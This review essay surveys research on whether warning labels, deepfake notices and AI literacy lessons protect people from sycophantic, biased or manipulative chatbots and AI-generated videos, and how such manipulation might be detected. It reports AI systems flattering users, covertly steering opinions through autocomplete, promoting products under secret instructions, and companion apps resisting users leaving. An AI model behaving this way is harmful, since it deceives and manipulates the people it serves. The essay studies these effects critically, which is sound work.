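Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the conversations about real conflicts with 2,610 people. This time everyone got the agreeing chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat varied. One group had no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

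The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, much as in the experiments on political messages. Both explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their interest in using it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But neither warning had a statistically significant effect on people's belief that they had been in the right, which fell by 0.08 or 0.09, or on their willingness to repair the conflict, which hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

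The results support a more cautious conclusion. The researchers decided beforehand to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of d = 0.15. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning meets that standard. The drop in perceived objectivity (0.11) is about as large as the drop in that belief. Only the drop in objectivity is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the warnings affected it more.

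The data do rule out a large benefit. In the similar conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right by roughly d = 0.6, judging from the reported confidence interval. We can compare the longer warning's effect with that figure:

best estimate of the share removed: 0.09 / 0.6 ≈ 15%

largest share the interval allows: 0.20 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

So the warning probably reduced flattery's influence, but by much less than half. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

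### Feeling understood, and thinking of other people

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through their feelings. Participants rated how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and none of the labels lowered these ratings. A person may accept that the chatbot sides with everyone and still feel supported after talking to it.

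Something similar can happen without AI. In *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that flattery still influences people who recognize it as insincere. They explain this with "dual attitudes", the idea that a considered opinion can exist alongside a more automatic reaction without replacing it. A saver might decide that the chatbot's praise is worthless and still feel a little surer about cryptocurrency.

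Two details fit this explanation poorly. Cheng and colleagues wrote some of the replies to the imagined quarrels in a humanlike style and others in a machine-like one, and agreement had its effect in both. If the effect came mostly from warmth, the machine-like replies should have been less effective. Also, people reported their belief that they were in the right on a questionnaire, just as they reported their trust in the chatbot, so that belief isn't an automatic reaction.

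A simpler explanation is that people thought the warning applied to somebody else. In what psychologists call the third-person effect, people agree that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The banner's wording made this easy because it warned about agreement "even when you are wrong". Someone who feels wronged by a friend can believe that warning and still conclude that this time the chatbot agrees because they are right.

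A warning about the user's own case would be harder to dismiss. The chatbot could retell the quarrel from the friend's side, answer that version too, and show the user both replies. If it also said the friend was completely in the right, the user would have specific evidence that its support means little. The comparison would also show the user the friend's perspective, so researchers would need to test the effects of the evidence and the perspective separately.

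### Sentences that people finish with AI

An autocomplete tool suggests the next few words as someone writes, and the writer can accept them by pressing a key. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these suggestions favor one side of an issue, using two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes how the experiments worked in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

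In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from a model instructed to favor the tests. Those who received suggestions were nearly half a point more favorable to the tests on a five-point scale. Most of them considered the model reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

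A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and saw no suggestions as they wrote. The suggestions changed people's views more than the list did, so learning from the arguments they contained probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people putting the assistant's views into their own essays.

People also saw the list only once, before they started, whereas suggestions kept appearing until shortly before the final survey. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who never accepted a suggestion. They may have written in reply to the suggestions, or taken the subject of their next sentence from them. But because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, comparing this group with the rest isn't a randomized comparison and can't show how much the act of writing contributed.

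In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions; "nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

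Naaman had suggested a reason three years earlier, after a previous version of the experiment. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), he said that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts. Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion knowledge assumes that people can see a persuader and ask what the persuader wants, but someone rereading a half-finished essay sees only their own argument.

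Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't design the experiments to identify the psychological mechanism, but Williams-Ceci named three candidates, and they have different implications for warnings.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion. A writer who opposes fracking but has just defended it can relieve that discomfort by deciding that fracking isn't so bad. An early warning might even make this worse, because people who knew about the bias and wrote the essay anyway can't easily blame the assistant.

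Self-perception means working out what we think from what we have said or done. On this account, writers reread their essay and conclude that they must support fracking. A warning afterwards should then help, because it gives them another explanation for what they wrote. It didn't help, which is some evidence against the account.

**Biased scanning** means that the arguments for one side are fresher in the writer's memory. A warning doesn't supply the missing arguments, so this account best fits the failure of both early and late warnings. It also suggests that having people write a paragraph for the other side before they give their opinion could help.

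### Confessions that never happened

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI in which someone appears to say or do something they never did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked whether such a video still affects people who know it is fake. They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before.

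In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 people, a video showed a fictional local official named John Carter appearing to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some viewers first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the admission. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone whose only evidence is fake.

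In the second experiment, average guilt ratings were 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 with the warning and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's influence:

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

The third experiment, with 223 people, produced a similar pattern with a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat.

Some viewers may have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was fake. Across the three experiments, 129 viewers who had read a warning said this. Half of them (64) still judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 10% to 12% of viewers in the two control groups.

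Of all the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people were influenced by something they knew was false. But "knew" is probably too strong, because the group included people who answered only "maybe" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think the man may be guilty. The average guilt rating among believers in the first experiment was 0.87, close to "maybe yes".

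Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that, because Carter and the fake video were both fictional, participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, just as moviegoers call a character a murderer while knowing that the film is fiction. Participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but the researchers can't rule it out.

### Gaps, vivid images and bad impressions

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested deepfake warnings with much larger groups, 1,250 people in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a politician driving the car. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false" made viewers think the politician less guilty, but they still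 rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video.

The researchers also tried to discredit the woman by introducing her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. This lowered guilt ratings too, but it didn't make the warning more effective. Together, the warning and this introduction cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a group that got no warning and was told she was a respected doctor.

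Spearing and colleagues explain the remaining influence by a gap in people's understanding of the event. If the accusation is false, people no longer know who drove the car away. They dislike having an incomplete account, so they keep relying on the discredited information until they have a replacement. If that is right, a warning should work better when it comes with an alternative account. The researchers cite an experiment whose results partly fit this prediction. A general warning about AI errors alone didn't reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article, but a warning combined with a later correction removed that influence entirely.

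Another possibility is that a video leaves a more vivid memory than a one-sentence warning. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, only 13% of warned viewers gave the warning as their sole reason for not finding Carter guilty. Even viewers who thought the video was fake tended to mention flaws they had seen in it instead of the warning. However, the experiments didn't compare a video with a written version of the same confession, so they don't show that the images were responsible.

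*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake of a real politician making extreme statements. Most found the deepfakes hard to believe, but liked the politicians less after watching them. A point-by-point fact-check made the videos even less believable but didn't repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Most of that damage faded within a week.

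Viewers rejected the speech as evidence but kept some of the dislike it had aroused. A gap in the story can't easily explain this result, since viewers had no mystery to solve. Their bad impression of the politician may not have depended on believing the speech was real, much as an insulting cartoon can make someone look ridiculous even though no one takes it as fact. The videos didn't change viewers' opinions on the issues.

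### Resistance without recognition

People may be able to resist an influence without recognizing it. Clark and Lewandowsky found weak evidence of this in their second experiment. Viewers who read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist were no more likely to think the video of Carter was fake, but the reminder lowered their ratings of his guilt about as much as the specific warning did. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who saw a real video, so it seems to have produced general doubt rather than better detection.

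*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with chatbots. It tested a browser tool in which an animated dog alerts users to manipulative replies, including flattery and favoritism toward a brand. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations, compared with 53.7% among people who were alerted when a tactic appeared. Lessons about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect, and neither did alerts that required a written answer.

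By the study's measure, most participants didn't recognise the manipulation. They could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged one that contained a manipulative tactic, and those who received the effective alerts didn't report greater awareness afterwards. Flagging may be a poor measure, because people have little reason to report something an alert has just pointed out. The groups were also small, at about 30 people each, and the plain alerts didn't work significantly better than the ones that required an answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people who had correctly identified an assistant's steering still often chose the product it promoted, though some may have wanted that product anyway.

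The strongest evidence that a simple warning can help comes from research on political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots instructed to change their attitudes. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound convincing without being balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side. Across the study's two experiments, this kind of warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

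The true reduction may be larger. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8.4 points, but the chatbot usually argued against a participant's first answer, so some of that movement may be the same kind of drift as in the DISARM experiment. If so, the warning removed more than half of the chatbot's real influence.

In one of the experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a card that revealed a chatbot's actual instructions. Perhaps those details also added little, and people needed only to learn that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade them.

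Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence but didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI, while the banner about flattery lowered trust without reliably affecting influence. One trust question was about AI in general and the other about the chatbot in the conversation. Even so, resisting influence doesn't seem to require a fall in trust.

Resisting persuasion isn't always desirable either. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them in a short message that the model was biased against their side made it less persuasive, so more of them kept the mistaken belief.

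### Where warnings worked and where they didn't

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The chatbot may be manipulative, with tactics and incentives marked | During the chat | Everyday advice | Shift 78% smaller |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, method and orders to hide the aim | Before the chat | A public policy | Shift about half as large |
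| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt chatbots to persuade | Before the chat | A political issue | Shift 48% smaller |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | This reply contains a manipulative tactic | As it appeared | Travel and work choices | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | This video is a deepfake | Just before watching | A stranger's guilt | Influence about 63% smaller in one experiment |
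| Hameleers and colleagues | The statements in the video are false | Just after watching | Liking for a politician | Belief fell, but the damage remained |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree even when the user is wrong | Throughout the chat | The user's own conduct | No reliable change |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Before or after writing | A political issue | No reduction |

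Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Clark and Lewandowsky compared warned viewers with people who hadn't heard the confession, and found that some influence remained. Orchinik and Rand compared warned people with unwarned ones, and found that the warning reduced the influence. By the first standard, a deepfake warning that removed 63% of the effect looks like a failure, while by the second, a chatbot warning that removed 48% looks like a success. The results for flattery, autocomplete and damaged reputations most need explaining.

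Timing doesn't explain why some warnings work and others don't. Warning people beforehand worked for political chatbots but not for autocomplete. During conversations, marking particular replies helped, but a permanent banner about flattery did not. People may have stopped noticing the banner, whereas a new alert draws attention to a specific sentence. Williams-Ceci's team has wondered whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better than one before or after the task.

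The banner may have failed against flattery partly because its wording was weak. It had only two short sentences, and even its effects on trust were small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card was much longer. But length alone can't determine whether a warning works, because a single line about a deepfake, followed by a short definition, had a large effect.

What people want to believe seems to matter more. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against participants' opinions, so the warning gave them a reason to keep those opinions. Heeding the warning about flattery required people to consider that they might have treated someone badly. Smith and colleagues' chatbots also pushed people toward statements they had initially rated low. The experiment with real politicians is a problem for this explanation, though. Supporters' opinions of the politicians fell the most, even though supporters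 had the most reason to dismiss the deepfakes. But their opinions also had the furthest to fall, since opponents already disliked the politicians.

The remaining possibility is that a warning works when people rely on the source. If a chatbot persuades a voter because it seems impartial, learning that it is biased should make it less persuasive. But if people rely on an essay they wrote or a feeling of dislike, discrediting the source doesn't remove the basis of their judgment. The best comparison is between people who used the political chatbots and people who used the writing assistant. Both groups judged political issues and learned about possible bias beforehand, but only those who used the writing assistant had put the arguments into their own words.

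This account has exceptions too. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research by Carrella and colleagues in which warnings didn't significantly change the effect of political messages tailored to the reader, even though the readers hadn't written anything themselves. Perhaps knowing that someone chose an argument to suit you doesn't make the argument seem worse. The comparison with the writing assistant is also between separate experiments that used different models and warnings.

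A single experiment could test both explanations. Every participant would get the same warning, but the AI would either support or oppose their opinion, and would do so either in a chat or through suggestions in an essay they were writing. If wanting to believe matters more, the warning should work whenever the AI opposes the participant, even in the essay. If authorship matters more, the warning should work in the chat whichever side the AI takes.

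## Whether understanding AI in general protects people

A warning helps only if somebody posts it, and a firm that wants to mislead its customers won't. AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and can't do, doesn't have this weakness because people take it with them from one chatbot to the next.

Understanding AI in general could change people's attitude to it, their ability to spot its errors, or their resistance to its influence. One of these can change without the others. A saver might come to dislike chatbots but still miss a fee that one misstates. Another might catch every such error but still put $20,000 into cryptocurrency because a chatbot called the plan bold.

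### What the teaching is supposed to do

Advocates of AI literacy usually argue that people who know how a system works and where it fails can better judge when to rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that AI models' published test scores mean little to most users, who need a plain summary of how well a model is likely to perform.

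Teachers often explain that a language model predicts the next word. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to what actually came next in a huge collection of writing. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true, so a confident tone is no evidence of knowledge. Teachers hope this explanation will dispel the magic, as Weizenbaum expected in 1966.

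Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four frameworks for teaching people about AI, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to operate AI tools, evaluate the output and behave responsibly. Lund and Teel think this produces careful consumers and little more. They want students to also ask whose knowledge and interests a system reflects, and to take part in governing it. A student researching housing policy, for instance, would ask what a chatbot counts as evidence and whose views its answer leaves out.

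Asking about interests is more useful against manipulation than knowing about word prediction, because it could lead a saver to wonder who pays for the advice. But Lund and Teel don't test whether students who learn to ask such questions are harder to influence. They also suggest that the frameworks neglect power because the institutions behind them are "typically the same institutions that create AI systems." But none of their four examples comes from a company that sells chatbots.

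### How much the next-word account explains

Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, doubt that technical explanations are enough to remedy what they call philosophical vertigo, the disorientation people feel when AI unsettles their ideas about what has a mind and which sources deserve trust. In their view, describing chatbots as only machines that predict words is arguably too simple, and people who accept that description will still respond to social cues.

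*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two arguments against attributing a mind to language models and finds neither decisive. The first is that models fail in strange ways, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, in which case the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. The second is that a model's training explains its behavior, so we don't need to assume that it has thoughts. They think it can be reasonable to say that a chatbot believes or knows something, but they urge far more caution about consciousness.

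Someone trained to ask about interests would notice that Shanahan works for Google's parent company and that two of the four philosophers who wrote *Deflating Deflationism* work for Google, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

The practical lesson for savers holds whether or not chatbots have beliefs, because even if a chatbot believes what it says about a fund, its fluency doesn't make the belief true. The next-word account has a different weakness as protection against manipulation. It leaves out the most relevant facts: later training on people's preferences can produce flattery, and a firm can put secret sales instructions in the system prompt. A saver who has learned only that chatbots predict words might conclude that they can't have an agenda.

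### Social responses that survive an explanation

Pollak and colleagues also argue that humans evolved to detect agents everywhere and that social cues trigger this tendency most strongly, so people can't switch it off at will. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the result "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive or emotional language gives the impression of a mind, and they think that knowing the language comes from a computer may not be enough to stop people from responding as if it came from a mind.

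Pollak and colleagues describe the Garland test, named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*. A system passes if a person thinks it is conscious while knowing that it is artificial. In a stronger version, the person also has a reasonable technical understanding of how it works. In an "anti-Garland" version, a chatbot keeps denying that it is conscious and the user concludes that it is lying. Pollak and colleagues believe that current systems already pass the ordinary test with many users, and cite polling in which about 10% of adults said AI is already conscious. That poll doesn't show how many of those people understood the technology, so it isn't evidence about the stronger version.

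Their other evidence is also weaker than the claim. They cite the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but it tested labels saying that AI had written a message, not explanations of how AI works. In a more relevant study, learning that a robot lacked human psychological capacities reduced some of children's humanlike impressions of it and lowered their trust on some measures, but they felt just as close to it.

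Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran a better test with adults and language models. They made three videos, each less than five minutes long. One explained how language models generate text, one presented them as tools, and one as potential companions. In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings, but the mechanical explanation didn't change them.

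The second experiment, with 604 people, also measured how they used a model's answers when looking up facts. Those who had watched the mechanical explanation were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

Pollak and colleagues are therefore right that explaining the mechanism may leave intact people's impression that a chatbot has a mind. The explanation may still be useful, because people can handle a chatbot's answers more carefully without changing their minds about what it is. But inconsistent answers are fairly easy to spot because the flaw is visible in the text, while slanted advice that is friendly and consistent shows no such flaw.

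### Attitudes to AI

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. Many people assume the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those with more knowledge of AI.

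In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so ten more would go with a rating about half a point lower. In another study, of 1,006 Americans, those who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical, and this perception statistically accounted for part of their greater preference for it, which fits what Weizenbaum expected.

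However, knowing more about AI doesn't simply make people wary of it. People who knew more also considered AI more capable and feared it less. They were less keen on it for tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities, but keener on it for tasks that don't.

These studies compared people who already differed in knowledge, so they can't show how teaching the less knowledgeable group would affect them. They also measured people's willingness to use AI rather than how easily it influenced them, and a person who seldom consults a chatbot may be just as easy to influence when they do.

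### Spotting errors

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian high school students. They randomly assigned 19 to read a text, about four minutes long, on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then attempted eight math puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer that they could accept or reject. Half of the answers were wrong.

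| What students read | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

The lesson had no statistically significant effect on how often students rejected wrong answers, but students who had read it rejected significantly more correct ones. The last column shows how well each group told good advice from bad, and the lesson seems to have made students worse at this.

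The paper's title is too definite for a study of so few students. The reported averages and their spread give a 95% confidence interval for the effect on wrong answers that runs from about 27 points fewer to 13 points more, so the lesson could have halved the problem without the study detecting it. Students may also have had a good reason to reject correct answers, since doing so gave them the chance to solve the puzzle themselves, which a lesson on using ChatGPT wisely might well encourage. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

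Longer teaching with practice has done better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The students learned how language models work and fail, judged replies, predicted whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, and rewrote prompts that didn't. Two days later, they and a control group that had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

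Students who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the faulty prompts, while the control group accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final answers scored slightly higher. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often, which suggests the workshop did more than make students suspicious.

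Clerc and colleagues could not assign students individually, so they assigned whole classes by timetable. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, so the 76 workshop students and 40 controls may have differed from the start. The errors also came from badly written prompts, and a student can often notice such errors by comparing the reply with the problem. Clerc and colleagues say they did not cover detecting sycophancy or checking facts against outside sources.

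Practice may matter because general suspicion doesn't help people identify which answers to doubt. TRR 318, a German research center, describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people sorted geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be skeptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Knowledge can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on a study in which everyone using ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it most.

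### Resistance to influence

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured resistance directly. The 274 American participants either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, in which they guessed the next word, imitated sample answers, and chose the replies that would earn a higher reward. Each participant then talked to one of three GPT-4o chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped participants book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" hotels.

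Across the three situations, people who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The chatbot that asked for money without a cause persuaded 32.4% of the people who had watched the video. If the game had the same effect on the odds there as overall, the figure after playing it would be about 22%:

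odds without the game: 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48

odds with the game: 0.48 × 0.58 ≈ 0.28

share persuaded: 0.28 / 1.28 ≈ 22%

The true effect could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower odds to only 4% lower. Participants also knew they wouldn't really have to pay.

It isn't clear that understanding the mechanism protected players. The game also showed them examples of manipulation, had them produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how models use emotional appeals. Players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, but these ratings didn't predict who resisted. Nor did trust in AI, which fell about equally in both groups. In Orchinik and Rand's political experiments, a few sentences about how chatbots can persuade also helped. Perhaps both lessons helped because of what they taught about persuasion. Researchers could test this by giving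 one group a version of the game that covers only word prediction and training, and another group a version that covers only persuasion.

The game reduced donations to the charity as well as payments to the chatbot with no cause, so some of the resistance was indiscriminate. Fan and colleagues interpret the hotel ratings as a sign of better judgment, because players rated that chatbot 6.2 out of 7 for truthfulness, compared with 5.3 from non-players. Although the researchers classed the hotel chatbot as ethical, it steered people toward particular hotels, and they counted about 15% of its sentences as using scarcity to persuade. Players who found it more truthful may have learned to resist an open request for money but not to notice a slanted recommendation.

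It is unknown how long any of these effects last, because Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session and Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a whole course in which students grew frustrated after AI failures that had consequences for their work. By the end, they accepted AI advice in areas where they had checked that it was reliable, and verified or overruled it when more was at stake. These are a teacher's informal observations, with no control group. The paper suggests a randomized trial that would follow students' actual decisions after a delay, and a game in which learners build a flattering chatbot.

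### Users who catch a chatbot flattering them

Some people work out for themselves that a chatbot is flattering them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and analyzed how users recognize and respond to sycophancy.

Many chatbot users become suspicious when a reply opens with stock praise. Some then test the chatbot by proposing a business idea they know is bad, asking the same question with the opposite slant, or pretending to be somebody else. Others ask a different chatbot or look in a book. To get franker answers, users give the chatbot standing instructions or tell it to play a critic.

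The saver tempted by cryptocurrency could use the same tests. They could start a new conversation, claim to favor leaving everything in the bank, and see whether the chatbot praises that too. This takes a minute and requires no knowledge of how language models work.

Some of these methods work less well than others for people who need advice. Users can catch the chatbot praising a bad idea because they already know the idea is bad, and a saver who could judge an investment that well would have less need for its advice. The forum also can't show how many users never notice the flattery, or whether those who notice it make better decisions.

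People who notice a chatbot's sycophancy may not object to it, either. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming replies for emotional support. These users already count on the chatbot to affirm them, so a lesson on sycophancy would tell them little new about it.

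## Informing users or changing systems

Labels, warnings and lessons rely on users to resist manipulation by a chatbot. Users have to read the notice or remember the lesson in each conversation. The alternative is to make the companies that build and run chatbots keep manipulation out of them.

### Finding manipulation in a reply

Someone has to detect a tactic before anyone can warn users about it. The DISARM interface avoided this problem because Smith and colleagues could read the chatbot's plan for each reply. A firm that wants to deceive its customers won't disclose such a plan.

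The researchers had also tried working from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies, and a language model tried to classify replies in the same way. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people judge the same 100 replies and each calls half of them manipulative. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

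The kappas between the two researchers ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which in this example would mean agreeing on 68 to 74 replies. The kappas between the language model and the researchers ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, or about 51 to 55 replies, barely better than chance.

The moderate agreement between the humans may be the harder problem, because developers can't train or grade a detector properly if people dispute the right answers. Such disputes are likely if, as Klenk argues, manipulation depends on why someone chose a method of influence, because a reply rarely shows that. His example, "you promised to give it to me!", can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and you can't tell which from the words alone.

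Some manipulative tactics leave traces in the wording. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues reported that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had trained language models to recognize fearmongering, scapegoating and attempts to set one group against another. But a chatbot can manipulate users without any of these tactics, for example by secretly rating one fund slightly too high.

Flattery is hard to detect too. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could tell from a reply alone whether a model had kept its usual opinion or reversed it to match the user's preference. The best detector, which they had trained on thousands of examples, was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors did worse on models they had not been trained on, which is a serious drawback because new models appear every few weeks.

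A detector like this would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are sycophantic, and that the detector is right about 65% of each kind:

correct warnings: 50 × 0.65 ≈ 33

false warnings: 950 × 0.35 ≈ 333

Only about one warning in eleven would be correct. If the company reduced the chatbot's sycophantic replies to 10 in 1,000, the share of correct warnings would fall to about one in 54. Warnings that depend on a detector therefore become less useful as the chatbot improves, unless the detector improves too.

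Some ChatGPT users already repeat a question in a new conversation to catch flattery. This might work better than inspecting a single reply, and a browser tool could do it automatically.

### What accurate warnings can cost

Even accurate warnings may become less effective over time. Participants in Smith and colleagues' early interviews thought repeated warnings could become a burden, so the final version of DISARM interrupts users only once. The researchers also cite computer security research that found people stop noticing warnings they see often.

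Warnings might also make people distrust honest chatbots. Smith and colleagues measured participants' general trust in AI before the study and again after telling them all that the chatbot had manipulated them. Trust fell both with and without DISARM. DISARM users lost significantly more trust on only one of the four questions, about whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind (d = 0.32). Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from learning about the manipulation rather than from using DISARM, and it would partly hurt the makers of honest chatbots.

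An interface that flags manipulation may also reassure people that it is safe to keep talking, a danger that Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". They would prefer interfaces that offer a way out when manipulation is severe or persistent, such as a new conversation, a different chatbot or a source that isn't AI.

Disclosure can even increase compliance. Smith and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest in which people felt more pressure to follow advice once they had reason to distrust it. Turning down an adviser who has admitted to earning a commission can feel like accusing them. It is unclear whether people feel this pressure with software, although some users were polite to companion apps that tried to stop them from leaving.

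### Building chatbots that don't manipulate

The case for changing the system is strongest where warnings have had the least effect. A banner about flattery didn't reliably change people's judgment of their own quarrels, and warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its influence. If the chatbot had not flattered anyone and the assistant had offered both sides, users would have had no flattery or bias to resist. Such changes also protect people who never read warnings, and don't have to be repeated in every conversation.

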